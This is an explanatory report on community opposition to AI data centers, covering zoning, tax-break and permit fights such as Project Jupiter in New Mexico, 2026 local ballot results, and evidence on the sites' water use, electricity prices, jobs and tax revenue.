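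| Stage | Who decides | What opponents can do | How a developer can respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Private owner or public body | Persuade the owner not to sell, challenge a public sale | Find another site |
| Rezoning | Council or county board, sometimes voters | Speak at hearings, petition for a referendum | Postpone, shrink the project, apply elsewhere, sue |
| Tax breaks | County, city or state | Demand conditions, sue over the procedure | Offer payments, threaten to leave |
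| Air and water permits | Mostly state agencies | Send comments, demand a hearing, appeal | Change the design |
| Power and fuel | Utility, state regulators, landowners on the route | Oppose the agreement, ask landowners to refuse | Build a private power plant, change the route |
| Construction | Local building officials | Seek a court order or a moratorium | Claim an existing right to build |

Opponents usually have their best opportunity when a data center needs rezoning. If the land is zoned only for farms or houses, elected officials have to vote to change the zoning, and they have wide discretion to refuse. If the zoning already allows data centers, officials generally have to approve any plan that meets the written rules, even if many people object. Campaigners therefore have good reason to get the zoning code changed before a developer applies.

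In some states, residents can also force a public vote on a rezoning by collecting signatures. In four such votes in Wilmington, Ohio, on 3 November 2026, voters rejected every proposal to rezone residential land for industry and allow data centers on it (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*).

A refusal by one government may not end a project. Tucson's city council rejected Project Blue, a $3.6 billion complex on 290 acres, in August 2025, but the surrounding Pima County approved a land sale and rezoning for it. Opponents sued the county the following January, according to Deseret News' *Tuscon fights back against data center proposal* (2026). They accuse officials of using phony "potential" plans for the land to hide the project's real purpose.

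Tax breaks usually need a separate vote, so opponents can ask officials to refuse them or attach conditions. Voters in Perry, Ohio, now require developers of hyperscale data centers to give the community financial guarantees if they want certain tax incentives. This doesn't stop anyone from building, but it protects the town if a developer abandons a project halfway through.

A large site also needs an agreement with the local utility on how much power it will get and who pays for new lines and power stations. State regulators often have to approve the terms in technical proceedings, where lawyers and engineers are more useful to opponents than a large turnout. A developer can avoid much of this by building its own power plant, but then it needs an air permit and a fuel supply, and opponents can contest both.

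A moratorium halts new approvals for a set time, usually so that a council can write rules for a kind of building its code doesn't cover. It works best against projects that don't yet have permits. In many states, a developer who has permits and has started work has a legal right to finish, so a campaign that begins late may not stop the project it was protesting, though it may stop later ones.

Developers sometimes cause delays themselves. In Palm Beach County, Florida, officials were due to hear the application for a data center called Project Tango on 23 April 2026. The applicant's law firm asked to postpone the hearing to 15 July, and WUSF's *Hearing over Palm Beach County's contentious data center has been delayed* (2026) says county commissioners did not have to vote on the request. A developer may use the extra months to improve its plan or to let public anger fade. Either way, it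 is hard to tell how much of such a delay the opponents caused.

The cost of a delay depends on when it happens. Before construction, a six-month wait may cost the developer little more than staff time and an extension of its option on the land. Once the developer has borrowed $10 billion at 6 per cent, each month costs $50 million in interest, but by then it has far more reason to fight the campaign than to abandon the project.

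### The lawsuit over Project Jupiter

Project Jupiter, one of the cases in the AI Resist List, is a data center campus at Santa Teresa in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, near the Mexican border. It is part of Stargate, OpenAI's programme of very large computing sites. The opponents' *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2025) describes at least four data centers, gas power plants, a battery storage center and a desalination plant on at least 1,400 acres. Oracle will own the chips and OpenAI will use them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*. Epoch AI expects the site to have as much computing power as 5.1 million Nvidia H100 chips by late 2028.

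The county had understandable reasons for wanting the project. WNYC's *Worries over water* reports that one in four children there lives in poverty and that 40 informal settlements along the border need paved roads, sewers and public transport. The developers promised hundreds of jobs and threatened to take the project elsewhere if the county refused to help.

Doña Ana County commissioners voted four to one for $165 billion in industrial revenue bonds. Under these bonds, the county formally owns the buildings and equipment and leases them back to the developers, so the developers pay no property tax on them. Private lenders finance the project, so the county neither lends nor owes the $165 billion. In place of property tax, the developers will pay a flat $12 million a year, according to KVIA's *Doña Ana County Commissioners approve Borderplex IRBs amid public outcry*. That comes to $360 million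 over the 30-year agreement.

In October 2025 the New Mexico Environmental Law Center sued the Doña Ana County commissioners on behalf of Vivian Fuller and Jose Saldaña Jr., who both work for the community organisation Empowerment Congress. The suit challenges three ordinances that support Project Jupiter, according to KVIA's *Doña Ana County Commissioners sued over Project Jupiter support*. The lawyers argue that the developers' applications were incomplete, so the commissioners never properly considered the effects on the community, which the law required them to do. They want the court to declare the ordinances void.

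The county called the suit "an improper attempt to use the courts to halt legislation they dislike" and said that nobody had shown an actual injury. In a 2026 ruling, Judge Jennifer DeLaney let the case continue anyway and ordered the county to hand over the full record of its decision, according to Albuquerque Journal's *Judge*. But she refused to suspend the incentives in the meantime, so the developers could keep building.

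No ruling on whether the ordinances are valid has surfaced since. Even a complete win for the plaintiffs might not stop the project, because the suit challenges how the commissioners made their decision. The commissioners could hold a better hearing, consider the missing information and approve the same bonds again. The developers would be in much more trouble if the commission's membership had changed by then, or if their lenders had lost patience.

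The suit may have caused a short early delay. The county had planned to complete the bond agreement on 23 October 2025 but had not done so by early November, according to *Lawsuits may be slowing Project Jupiter's progress* (2025). Construction was under way by the time the agreements took effect.

Opponents have tried other legal routes. The Environmental Law Center filed a second suit in February 2026, alleging that commissioners broke the open meetings law by going into closed session just before the bond vote without saying precisely what they would discuss. KSFR's *New Mexico judge dismisses Project Jupiter data center lawsuit* (2026) reports that a judge dismissed a resident's separate suit but allowed him to refile it, and that an open government group brought its own case. Filing several suits raises the developers' legal fees and gives opponents more chances to find a sympathetic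 judge, but none of these suits had stopped construction by the autumn.

### Jupiter's missing power

The campaign over Jupiter's power supply has caused the developers more trouble than the lawsuit listed in the catalogue. The developers plan to generate their own electricity from natural gas, which requires an air permit from the state Environment Department and a new pipeline.

More than 7,000 public comments on the air permit led the department to hold a hearing and postpone its decision from April to July 2026, according to Prokop's *NM environment officials will hold public hearing on Project Jupiter air permits* (2026). Oracle then announced that Bloom Energy fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it, would replace the planned gas turbines and diesel generators. Oracle's *We've overhauled Project Jupiter's power plan* (2026) calls this "a change that shows we're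 listening".

Oracle also had its own interests in the change, as it said the new design offered a clearer path to complying with the state's energy law. In October it proposed a further revision that would cut the plant's permitted emissions by about 35 per cent, including more than 3 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. Oracle's *Project Jupiter Microgrid Cuts Permitted Emissions by 35%* attributes the revision to technical questions from the state and feedback from the public. If greenhouse gases fell by the same 35 per cent, the permit would still allow more than 5 million tons a year. In Gene Sharp's terms this is accommodation, because the developers made a real concession but kept the project.

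The pipeline met stronger resistance from one official, State Land Commissioner Stephanie Garcia Richard. About 16 of the route's nearly 18 miles cross federal land, where the Bureau of Land Management gave the work expedited permission, according to Construction Owners' *BLM expedites Green Chile pipeline review for New Mexico Project Jupiter*. The route also crosses state land, and Garcia Richard refused permission there in March and again after the pipeline company asked her to reconsider. News From The States reports that she wrote the pipeline would "undoubtedly" help Jupiter's investors but did not appear to bring significant benefits to state lands.

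Those two refusals pushed the pipeline's planned start from 15 August 2026 to 1 February 2027, according to The Next Web's *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* (2026). Less than two miles of the route lies outside federal land, and some of that is private. A pipeline is useless with a gap in it, so the owner of a short stretch can have as much power to stop the project as the owner of the rest, unless the company can route the pipeline around that land.

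The two sides also fought over the air permit hearing. In July the Environment Department scheduled it for October in Sunland Park (Bowling, 2026, *NM Environment Department schedules October hearing for Project Jupiter air quality permit*). After the developers' lawyers objected to the date, the hearing officer moved it up to 14 September. The opponents' lawyers said he had not been impartial and asked for his disqualification, and he stepped aside, according to News From The States.

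In August the New Mexico Supreme Court put the whole permit proceeding on hold. The clean energy group New Energy Economy had argued that a hearing was premature while the pipeline still lacked its own approvals. The court also halted the use of a new well at the construction site (Willis: *New Mexico Supreme Court puts Project Jupiter air proceeding, emergency well authorization, on hold*, 2026). The group that challenged the well says it had already supplied millions of gallons of fresh water (Center for Biological Diversity: *New Mexico Supreme Court Pauses Illegal Water Use for Project Jupiter Construction*, 2026).

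State law normally requires a public hearing before anyone drills a well for a new use. In Daily Lobo's *NM Supreme Court pauses key elements of Project Jupiter development* (2026), Colin Cox, a lawyer for the Center for Biological Diversity, explained that an emergency rule lets a farmer about to lose a crop drill first and have the hearing later. He said the state engineer had applied this rule to a data center. *New Mexico DOJ files support for Project Jupiter permit petitions* (Lopez, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, supported both challenges and said agencies had cut corners for the project.

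On 17 September the court unanimously rejected both of the opponents' challenges (KUNM, *FRI*, 2026), and the permit process could resume (Salas, *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*, 2026). Even with the attorney general's support, the opponents' emergency petitions had paused the well for only 25 days.

In mid-October the developers had yet to start building the power plant because they were waiting for the air permit, according to Gentin's *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* (2026). The state had until 23 November to decide on the permit, News From The States reports. By the end of October, neither the Environment Department nor the hearing officer would say officially whether the department could meet this timeline, which Searchlight New Mexico's *Tensions increase over tight timeline for Project Jupiter's air quality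 permit* (2026) calls "unrealistic".

In early November the developers joined the state in asking to postpone the hearing. *State, developers ask to delay public hearing* (Gentin, 2026) reports that this was the first time they had wanted to slow the permit down, and that their finished buildings had no power. A permit on 23 November would have been of limited use anyway, since the pipeline was not due to deliver gas for another ten weeks.

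Project Jupiter is therefore delayed but still going ahead. Opponents have won a public hearing and a cleaner design, and the land commissioner's refusals have delayed the gas supply by nearly six months. Nobody has revoked the tax exemption or stopped work on the buildings. The case suggests that campaigners should look for decisions that a project can't proceed without, even when those decisions seem minor. The bonds are worth far more than a strip of state land, but the developers could keep building while a judge considered the bonds.

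### Google's data center in Canelones

The catalogue's Uruguayan case has fewer legal steps because the national government makes the main environmental decision. Google bought land in Canelones, next to the capital, in 2021. The environment ministry at first kept the planned water use confidential, and a researcher had to go to court to get the figure. In 2023, during a severe drought, Uruguayans learned that Google's original design would have used 7.6 million litres of water a day. The company switched to air cooling and announced in August 2024 that work had begun on the $850 million site.

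Movimiento por un Uruguay Sustentable, an environmental group, ran the online campaign that the catalogue features. According to Molnar, the organisers wanted to know how the data center would affect local air quality and what the area would gain beyond 50 promised jobs. They also asked how mining rare earths for the equipment would affect communities elsewhere. Molnar reports no answer from Google or the government. She calls the data center "proposed", although Google had announced the start of construction almost two years before she wrote.

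The change in cooling shows how useful disclosure can be. A question about litres per day has a clear answer, and a high number was very difficult for Google to defend during a drought. But the drought and the court case also contributed to the change, so the online campaign wasn't solely responsible. The campaign's own questions were also harder to turn into a demand, because even if Google had published a full account of its supply chain, no Uruguayan official could have changed conditions in a foreign mine.

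Opponents in Canelones also had fewer ways to block the data center than those in Santa Teresa. An American campaign that loses at the county level can try a state agency, a landowner or a referendum. Opponents in Uruguay had to persuade a ministry that wanted the investment, and the company could satisfy that ministry by fixing the most embarrassing part of its design.

### From county meetings to state law

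The local fights reached state legislatures in 2026, when lawmakers introduced more than 300 bills on data centers in six weeks. That count reflects political interest in the subject, but it is a poor measure of how much the law changed, because most bills in any legislature die without a final vote, and a bill about data centers could help developers or restrict them.

Maine's legislature went furthest early on by passing a statewide moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. Luccioni and LaCroix note that New York temporarily halted data center construction. A developer can't escape a state moratorium by crossing a county line, as it can with a local one. But a state moratorium is also harder for a governor to support, because the governor answers to towns that want a data center as well as to those that don't.

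Maine's towns could still act on their own after Mills's veto. On 3 November, Maine voters approved three six-month local moratoriums and one partial ban. Nationwide, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers that day, and Bonatesta counts 40 results in favor of limits.

| Result on 3 November 2026 | Measures |
|---|---|
| Approved full bans | 5 |
| Approved partial bans | 12 |
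| Approved six-month moratoriums | 3 |
| Approved rules on zoning, voter consent or financial guarantees | 5 |
| Approved advisory statements against data centers | 2 |
| Rejected rezonings and other measures that would have helped developers | 6 |
| Rejected advisory statements in support of data centers | 7 |
| Rejected a new review requirement | 1 |

The exception is Harwood, North Dakota, in the last row. The proposal also covered other industrial developments, so some people may have voted against it for reasons unrelated to data centers. Voters had also favored limits in all six local measures earlier in the year, bringing the total to 46 of 47. Three more votes were due in December, two in Clarksville, Arkansas, and one in Mandan, North Dakota.

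Nine of the 40 results were advisory, including all seven in Illinois. A council can ignore these, though its members may be reluctant to before their next election. The other 31 have legal effects that vary widely. Grove City, Ohio, now requires voter approval for any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day. Janesville, Wisconsin, requires it only for projects costing more than $450 million at one site. A developer with enough public support could still win approval under either rule.

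Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, names five Ohio communities that banned data centers outright and four that banned only those using more than 25 megawatts. Bonatesta counts only three full bans in the state, probably because she treats a ban with narrow exceptions as partial. A 25-megawatt limit would exclude nearly every hyperscale site but allow a smaller data center that serves a hospital or a bank.

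Developers have so far almost always lost once the question reaches a local ballot. That doesn't mean 98 per cent of American communities would vote the same way, because people collect signatures where a project has already angered the neighbours, or where they expect one to. A county content with its data centers has no reason to hold a vote on banning them.

### Does the opposition cross party lines?

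Hao has said that the movement against data centers "cut across political lines". Local results support her claim, since voters in Democratic states such as California, Illinois and New Jersey took the same side as voters in Kansas and Florida. In Adams County, Ohio, one of the most Republican parts of the state, voters approved two measures that bring unincorporated land under zoning rules, even though people in rural areas often dislike zoning more than any particular building.

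Statewide opinion in Ohio is similar. In October 2026, a Bowling Green State University poll found that 71 per cent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data center construction, according to Trapnell. Donald Trump won about 55 per cent of the vote there in 2024. If the poll's respondents had voted in roughly the same proportions, nearly half of his voters would have to favor the ban to reach 71 per cent, even if everyone else favored it. If 85 per cent of everyone else favored it, about 60 per cent of Trump voters would have to.

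This is calculated from the total, not taken from a published breakdown by party, and it can't show which group feels more strongly. Someone who only wants time to study the matter can easily support a "temporary ban", so support for a permanent ban would probably be lower. A question about a data center near the respondent's own home would measure something different, because people may accept one in the next county but oppose one on their own road.

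A farmer who objects to losing land, a retired couple who object to the noise of cooling fans, and a climate campaigner who objects to burning gas can all vote for the same moratorium. The breadth of this coalition is an advantage as long as the campaign is about one site. It would be much harder to keep the coalition together behind Molnar's demand for public control of AI infrastructure, which many conservatives would oppose on principle.

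The evidence that data centers change how people vote for candidates is weaker. Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, made them a central theme of his Senate campaign in Ohio, calling his Republican opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers". Brown won, but Democrats did very well generally, so he might have won with a different slogan. By Bonatesta's count, two days after the election the party had gained a net 262 state legislative seats, with some races undecided, and won majorities in at least 11 chambers.

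A better test would compare his gains over earlier Democratic candidates in places that have faced a data center proposal with his gains in similar places that haven't. If the issue changed votes, he should have gained more in the first group. Even then, some of those votes may have come from the extra newspaper coverage a candidate gets by taking up a popular complaint, rather than from the complaint itself.

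Officials clearly believe their seats are at risk. When Doña Ana County's lawyer asked the court to dismiss the suit over Jupiter's bonds, he argued that the proper remedy for a bad decision was an election, and pointed out that the project was already affecting two county commission races. Opponents might agree, but the developers may have finished the buildings by the time a new commission takes office.

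### Lawsuits by developers, and violence

Developers also use the courts. In 2025 the board of Saline Township, a farming community in Michigan, refused to rezone land for another Stargate site. The developer, Related Digital, and the landowners sued, accusing the township of exclusionary zoning, which means using zoning rules to ban a lawful kind of development. The township settled within weeks and let the project go ahead in return for conditions and payments.

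The developer got what it wanted without having to prove its case. A long lawsuit against a company backed by billions of dollars could cost a small township more than it spends on everything else in a year, and losing could leave it with no say over the design. Settling at least gave the board something to show residents. Other councils can draw the same conclusion before anyone sues them, so a few cases like this may affect towns well beyond those involved.

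The threat of a lawsuit also affects what campaigners should ask for. Full bans are the most vulnerable to legal challenge where state law forbids communities to exclude a legitimate use of land. A limit on size or power is easier to defend because it still allows some data centers. A refusal based on specific findings about traffic, noise or water is also easier to defend, because it gives a judge something to review other than the board's dislike of the project.

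Higher levels of government can also help developers. The federal agency that sped up its review of Jupiter's pipeline had no power over the state land in its path, but a state legislature usually has power over its own towns. It can limit their control of zoning or take away their authority to decide on large projects, so a local ban lasts only while state law allows it.

The few violent attacks linked to opposition to data centers have been rightly condemned, since they endanger people over a decision that neighbours can contest in public. They are also likely to damage the campaigns. Opponents usually need three votes on a five-member board, whose members live nearby and have families. A frightened member is more likely to close a meeting or call the police than to change sides. Attacks also let a developer who is losing the argument about water or noise talk about safety instead.

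## What data centers do to water supplies, power bills and local budgets

Hao told Democracy Now! that data centers "consume an enormous amount of energy", consume fresh water and "are hiking up people's utility prices". The energy claim is easy to confirm. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) reports that data centers used about 4.5 per cent of American electricity in 2024 and over 20 per cent of Virginia's. It also cites a projection of 9 to 17 per cent nationally by 2030. The claims about water and prices are harder to test, because the effects depend on a data center's location, cooling system and contract terms.

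### Counting the water

Withdrawal is all the water someone takes from a river, lake or aquifer. Consumption is the part that doesn't go back, usually because it evaporates. A power station may withdraw a lot of river water to cool its steam and return most of it within minutes. A data center with evaporative cooling consumes much of the water it takes, because it gets rid of heat by letting the water evaporate.

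A data center's water footprint also includes water used elsewhere. Power stations use water to generate its electricity, and factories use water to make its chips. An environmental brief from Bowdoin College counts the water used in chipmaking as a separate category. A total that includes the power stations can be many times larger than the amount the data center uses on site.

Researchers at the University of California, Riverside, projected how much water AI would need worldwide in 2027. Masley (2025), in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, sets out their figures:

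| Projection for 2027 | Billion cubic metres | US gallons |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn, for data centers and their electricity | 4.2–6.6 | 1.1–1.7 trillion |
| Consumed, for data centers and their electricity | 0.38–0.60 | 100–158 billion |
| Consumed at the data centers themselves | 0.15–0.28 | 40–74 billion |

Consumption is about 9 per cent of withdrawal. Data centers account for 40 to 47 per cent of the consumption in this projection, but Masley also cites an American average of about 15 per cent. Axios' *Water joins energy as top AI flashpoint* (2026) reports a Bank of America estimate that electricity generation makes up roughly 75 per cent of the total footprint, which leaves about 25 per cent for everything else. The estimates differ partly because of hydroelectric power. Masley objects that the Riverside study counts evaporation from reservoirs behind dams but leaves out the rain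 that refills them.

Data centers consume little water on site by national standards. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centers consumed about 17 billion gallons on site in 2023, less than the country takes from its rivers, lakes and aquifers in two hours. Data centers have grown quickly since then, but even several times that amount would be a tiny share of national water use.

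Data centers can strain a small town's water supply even if their average use nationally is low. According to Masley, Google's data centers in The Dalles, Oregon, used 275 million gallons of water in a year, enough for about 7,500 people at 100 gallons per person per day. That would be equal to less than 1 per cent of household use in a city of a million, but about half of household use in a town of 15,000.

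Some evidence suggests that these local effects are common. *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) found that data center growth led to sustained increases in withdrawals from public water supplies in American counties. This doesn't mean the counties ran short, since a county with plenty of water can supply more without trouble. A dry county, though, may have to drill deeper or restrict other users. Yearly totals can also obscure peak demand, because evaporative cooling needs the most water during heatwaves, when gardens and farms do too.

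### The error in *Empire of AI*

Google proposed a data center in Cerrillos, a municipality of about 88,000 people in Santiago, Chile. Hao claimed in her book that it could use more than a thousand times as much water as the municipality's whole population. In November 2025 Andy Masley pointed out that this was impossible. He runs an organisation in Washington, D.C., for effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good.

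The calculation in the book's notes began with the figure of 169 litres of drinking water a second in Google's environmental filing, which comes to 5,329,584,000 litres a year. Hao divided this by the municipality's consumption in 2019 and got 1,045. That consumption was 5,097,946 cubic metres, but she took the figure to be in litres, and a cubic metre holds 1,000 litres.

| | As first published | With the right unit |
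|---|---|---|
| Data center's maximum use in a year | 5.33 billion litres | 5.33 billion litres |
| Residents' use in a year | 5.10 million litres | 5.10 billion litres |
| Data center's use divided by residents' use | 1,045 | 1.045 |
| Use per resident per day | 0.16 litres | 159 litres |

The last row shows how someone could have caught the mistake without seeing the original document, because nobody can drink, wash and cook with less than a glass of water a day.

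Hao (2025) published a correction on 17 December, thanked Masley and took full responsibility for not checking whether the number made sense. She explained that a Chilean government document had labelled cubic metres as litres. Masley had described the source she sent him slightly differently, saying its figures had no units and that she had asked for them in litres. Hao corrected her sentence to say that the data center could use more water than the population of Cerrillos.

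They still disagree about the 169 litres a second, the most Google would have been allowed to draw. Masley argues that companies apply for enough water to cover the hottest day with every machine running, and rarely use it all. The Dalles had a permit of about the same size and used around 20 per cent of it. At that rate, the Cerrillos site would have used 21 per cent as much water as the residents. At the 50 litres a second reported for Google's existing site in Quilicura, the town behind Quili.ai, it would have used 31 per cent as much.

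Hao kept the maximum because she thinks choosing any lower figure would be speculation, and because a company can ask for more water later. For example, Amazon cited climate change when it asked the government of Aragon in Spain to raise the limit for three data centers by 48 per cent. These are good reasons to print the maximum but weaker reasons to print it alone, because many readers will take "could use" as a forecast. The book could have added that a similar site used a fifth of its allowance.

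Masley also prefers to compare the data center with the wider water system, which serves about 650,000 people and supplied 54 billion litres in 2019. He estimates that the data center would probably increase demand by 3 per cent. He converted a million gallons a day to 1.77 billion litres a year, but it is about 1.4 billion, which makes the increase 2.6 per cent. The data center's maximum use would have been about 10 per cent of the system's supply. That is a lot for one customer during a drought that had already lasted nine years, so the residents had good reason to object without the thousandfold claim.

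Hao corrected a second passage. She had written that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027, but that is the Riverside projection for withdrawal. She changed the word to "use", described the water as predominantly fresh, and explained that some of it goes to generating electricity. Masley commended her for both changes.

The errors mattered because the story had spread well beyond the book. Hao had repeated the thousandfold comparison in an interview with Tech Policy Press, and Masley noted that the book had almost 1,000 Amazon reviews by the time he wrote. But one author's mistake doesn't prove Masley's broader claim, summarized in the introduction to Bateman and Masley (2026), that data centers "aren't especially resource-hungry". The claim holds for water nationally but fails where a single site takes a large part of a small supply.

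### Cooling that uses less water

Developers can avoid most on-site water consumption by cooling the machines with fans and chillers, or by circulating liquid in a closed loop. They have often preferred evaporation because it is cheaper and uses less electricity, according to Axios. Aaron Bilyeu of the developer Cloverleaf Infrastructure told the outlet that the public no longer accepts evaporative cooling. Google, for example, gave way in Uruguay and switched to air cooling.

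Dry cooling uses more electricity. If that extra electricity comes from a plant that evaporates river water, the total water saving is smaller than the saving at the data center. Dry cooling saves the most water when it runs on wind or solar power, which need no water to operate. It can still help a dry town when the electricity comes from a gas plant, if the plant draws on a river with water to spare.

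A council worried about its reservoir can limit a data center's water use on the hottest day as well as over the year, and require treated wastewater instead of drinking water. It can also make the company publish its meter readings, so that anyone can see whether a site uses 20 per cent of its permitted water or all of it.

### How one customer changes everyone's power bill

A new data center can make electricity cheaper for its neighbours. Much of a household's bill covers costs that stay the same however much power people use, such as the cost of poles, lines and existing power stations. Suppose a utility has $1 billion a year in fixed costs and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, which comes to 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If a data center buys another 2 billion kilowatt-hours and the existing system can supply them, the fixed cost falls to 8.3 cents per kilowatt-hour.

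If the utility instead has to spend another $400 million a year on lines and power stations, the fixed cost rises to 11.7 cents. The break-even point is $200 million a year. Whether the neighbours gain or lose depends on how much spare capacity the system had and whether the data center pays for the additions itself.

Prices can also rise through the wholesale market, where utilities and other suppliers buy power. Grid operators call on the cheapest power stations first, and the most expensive station they need sets the price paid to all of them. Extra demand brings in costlier stations and raises the price for everyone. This can happen even when a data center has paid in full for the lines that connect it to the grid.

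### Evidence that prices fell

The best evidence for a fall in electricity prices comes from Watten and colleagues, two of whom work at EPRI, a research institute that gets much of its money from electricity companies. They studied 48 states from 2015 to 2024. Developers may choose places where they expect power to stay cheap, which would make a simple comparison of states misleading, so the researchers looked for something that attracts data centers but has no direct effect on electricity prices.

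The researchers used the length of each state's roads in the 1947 plan for the interstate highways because fiber-optic cables, which data centers need, tend to follow those highways. After accounting for population and the size of the economy, they estimated that doubling a state's data center capacity lowered residential prices by 3.5 per cent. That figure is approximate, and applying their formula exactly gives 2.4 per cent.

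They also say that growth from 2019 to 2024 cut the average customer's price by 6 per cent, but they calculated this from the effect they estimated for the whole decade. Using their separate estimate for 2019–24 would give a cut of about 3 per cent.

The paper reports weaknesses in its method. The highway plan predicts data center growth only moderately well over the full period, and because the plan never changes, the researchers couldn't fully account for permanent differences between states. When they compared each state only with itself over time, without using the highways, the effect was close to zero. The study is good evidence that data centers didn't cause a large national price increase before 2025, but weaker evidence that they lowered prices by 6 per cent.

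Beer, Chan and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates*, a review of 11 studies. They found no evidence that other customers had subsidised data centers in the past, and note that Texas and Virginia had some of the largest increases in demand and the smallest increases in rates. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, paid for the review and read it before publication. The comparison between states is only a correlation. California's prices rose fastest largely because of wildfires, so they are weak evidence of how data centers affect rates.

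### Evidence that prices rose

Some county-level research, however, has found that data centers raise electricity prices. Daniel Yue and Yiyang Zeng compared counties before and after a data center opened and found that prices rose by about 5 per cent where they could measure the effect cleanly, according to Georgia Tech's *Data Centers Are Booming. Who Benefits?*. Alvarez and colleagues found a much smaller rise between 1995 and 2020, under 1 per cent when a county's data center revenue nearly tripled. This rise disappeared when they compared counties only with others in the same state. A later version of the paper used a different method and found that prices rose some years after the growth.

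The clearest case is PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, including Virginia. PJM holds auctions in which power stations promise to be available when demand peaks. Utilities and other suppliers pay for these promises and usually pass the cost on to their customers. State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) gives the price for each year, which runs from June to May:

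| Year of supply | Price per megawatt per day |
|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 |

A temporary cap held down the last three. Without it, the latest price would have been $554.72, according to Techstrong IT.

If a household needs 2 kilowatts when the grid is busiest, its share of these payments rises from $21 a year at the first price to $237 at the last, an increase of $18 a month. Utility Dive reported that PJM's independent market monitor attributed 38 per cent of the latest auction's $16.4 billion cost to data centers. For this household, 38 per cent would be about $90 a year.

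Data centers caused only part of the increase. Beer and colleagues attributed about half of the first jump, from $28.92 to $269.92, to growing demand, mostly from data centers, and the rest to changes in the auction's rules, power station closures and other factors. Demand from data centers has since been the dominant factor. PJM (2025) reported that its forecast of peak demand for 2027/28 was about 5,250 megawatts higher than the previous year's, and that data centers accounted for nearly 5,100 megawatts of that increase.

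Customers are also paying more because of data centers that haven't been built yet. In the December 2025 auction, the monitor attributed $6.5 billion in costs to data centers, about $6.2 billion of it to unbuilt sites, according to an earlier Utility Dive report. If some of those projects never open, households will have paid high prices for demand that was forecast but never arrived. High prices should eventually attract new power stations and bring costs down, but New Jersey's report found that investors are holding back, partly because they can't tell how much of the data center demand will materialize.

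The evidence from PJM fits with the study of highways better than it seems. Watten and colleagues used data that end in 2024, before the first high price took effect in June 2025, and they warn that shortages of gas turbines and transformers could reverse their result. When Hao said in May 2026 that data centers "are hiking up" prices, she was right about PJM's region but had much less support for the country as a whole.

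### Who pays for the next data centers

Texas shows how much data centers' effect on power bills depends on planning. In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) modelled what would happen if all 371 data center projects announced in the state were running by 2030. In their main case, which covers May to October, the projects would add 1.64 cents to each kilowatt-hour a household buys, or about $18 a month for a household that uses 1,100 kilowatt-hours.

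About two-thirds of the increase comes from higher wholesale prices and one-third from new transmission lines. If data centers paid nothing towards the lines, the increase would be 1.87 cents. If developers could build gas plants next to the data centers, it would fall to 0.92 cents. In this model, the location of new power stations affects what households pay about three times as much as the rule for sharing the cost of the lines. With the cheaper option, though, neighbours would live beside a gas plant like the one that residents near Project Jupiter oppose.

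The researchers do not present these figures as a forecast. Many announced projects will never open, and the result ranges from 1.28 to 2.26 cents depending on the weather alone. Cutting the announced demand by three quarters would reduce the wholesale part of the increase by only 40 per cent.

Utilities have started to write special contracts for very large customers. Beer and colleagues count at least 38 sets of these terms between 2018 and 2026, 30 of them from the last two years. They can include a minimum monthly payment, a contribution to construction costs, an exit fee and a contract length of more than ten years. For example, a utility might spend $500 million on lines for a data center that is due to repay $50 million a year. If the company leaves after three years, the other customers may have to cover the remaining $350 million, unless an exit fee requires the company to pay it.

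Critics doubt that these terms protect people as well as utilities say. Harvard ELI's *Extracting Profits from the Public* (2025) argues that it is "all but impossible" to verify a utility's claim that a special deal doesn't raise other customers' bills, because nobody can say precisely which customer caused which cost. The same problem weakens the finding that there is no evidence of past subsidies, because regulators who can't see costs clearly could miss a subsidy.

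Exit fees and minimum payments also do nothing about wholesale prices. To address those, PJM's monitor has proposed that new data centers be required to bring their own generation, or that the grid buy power for them separately on 15-year contracts, BTW Media reports. Their demand would then no longer raise the auction price for everyone else. Data centers could also help by cutting their use for a few hours on the hottest days, since those hours largely determine how much capacity the grid needs.

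### Jobs

Data centers need many construction workers, but a completed site often employs fewer than 100 permanent workers, according to Georgia Tech. Yue and Zeng still found that employment in a host county rose by about 3.5 per cent on average and the number of businesses by nearly 5 per cent. Suppliers and contractors account for much of the job growth beyond the data centers' own staff. The gains were in metropolitan counties, which already have such firms. Rural counties had no measurable growth in employment or new businesses, though their unemployment rates fell slightly.

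Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* also finds that data centers create local jobs, but fewer than advocates claim. Yue and Zeng found that wages rose by 5 per cent, while Brookings found no effect on wages and a 2 to 5 per cent increase in home prices. Homeowners may welcome that increase, but renters whose wages haven't changed will be worse off if rents rise too.

The complaint that data centers bring few jobs is therefore fair for the rural sites that developers often want, but less fair for a city's suburbs. A county can ask developers to hire locally during construction, but it can't increase the number of workers a data center needs once it is running.

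### Taxes and exemptions

The strongest financial argument for a data center is the property tax it pays. Loudoun County, Virginia, has the world's largest cluster of data centers and taxes the computers as well as the buildings. In 2024 the state legislature's auditors, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission, found that data centers supplied almost a third of the county's revenue. Data centers use few schools or social services, so the county can spend most of that money on residents or use it to lower other taxes. But computers lose value quickly, so the revenue would fall if companies stopped replacing them.

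Virginia as a whole fares less well than Loudoun. The state exempts qualifying data centers from sales tax on their equipment, and the same auditors put the cost of the exemption at $928 million in the 2023 financial year. Taxpayers across the state share that cost, while Loudoun collects much of the benefit.

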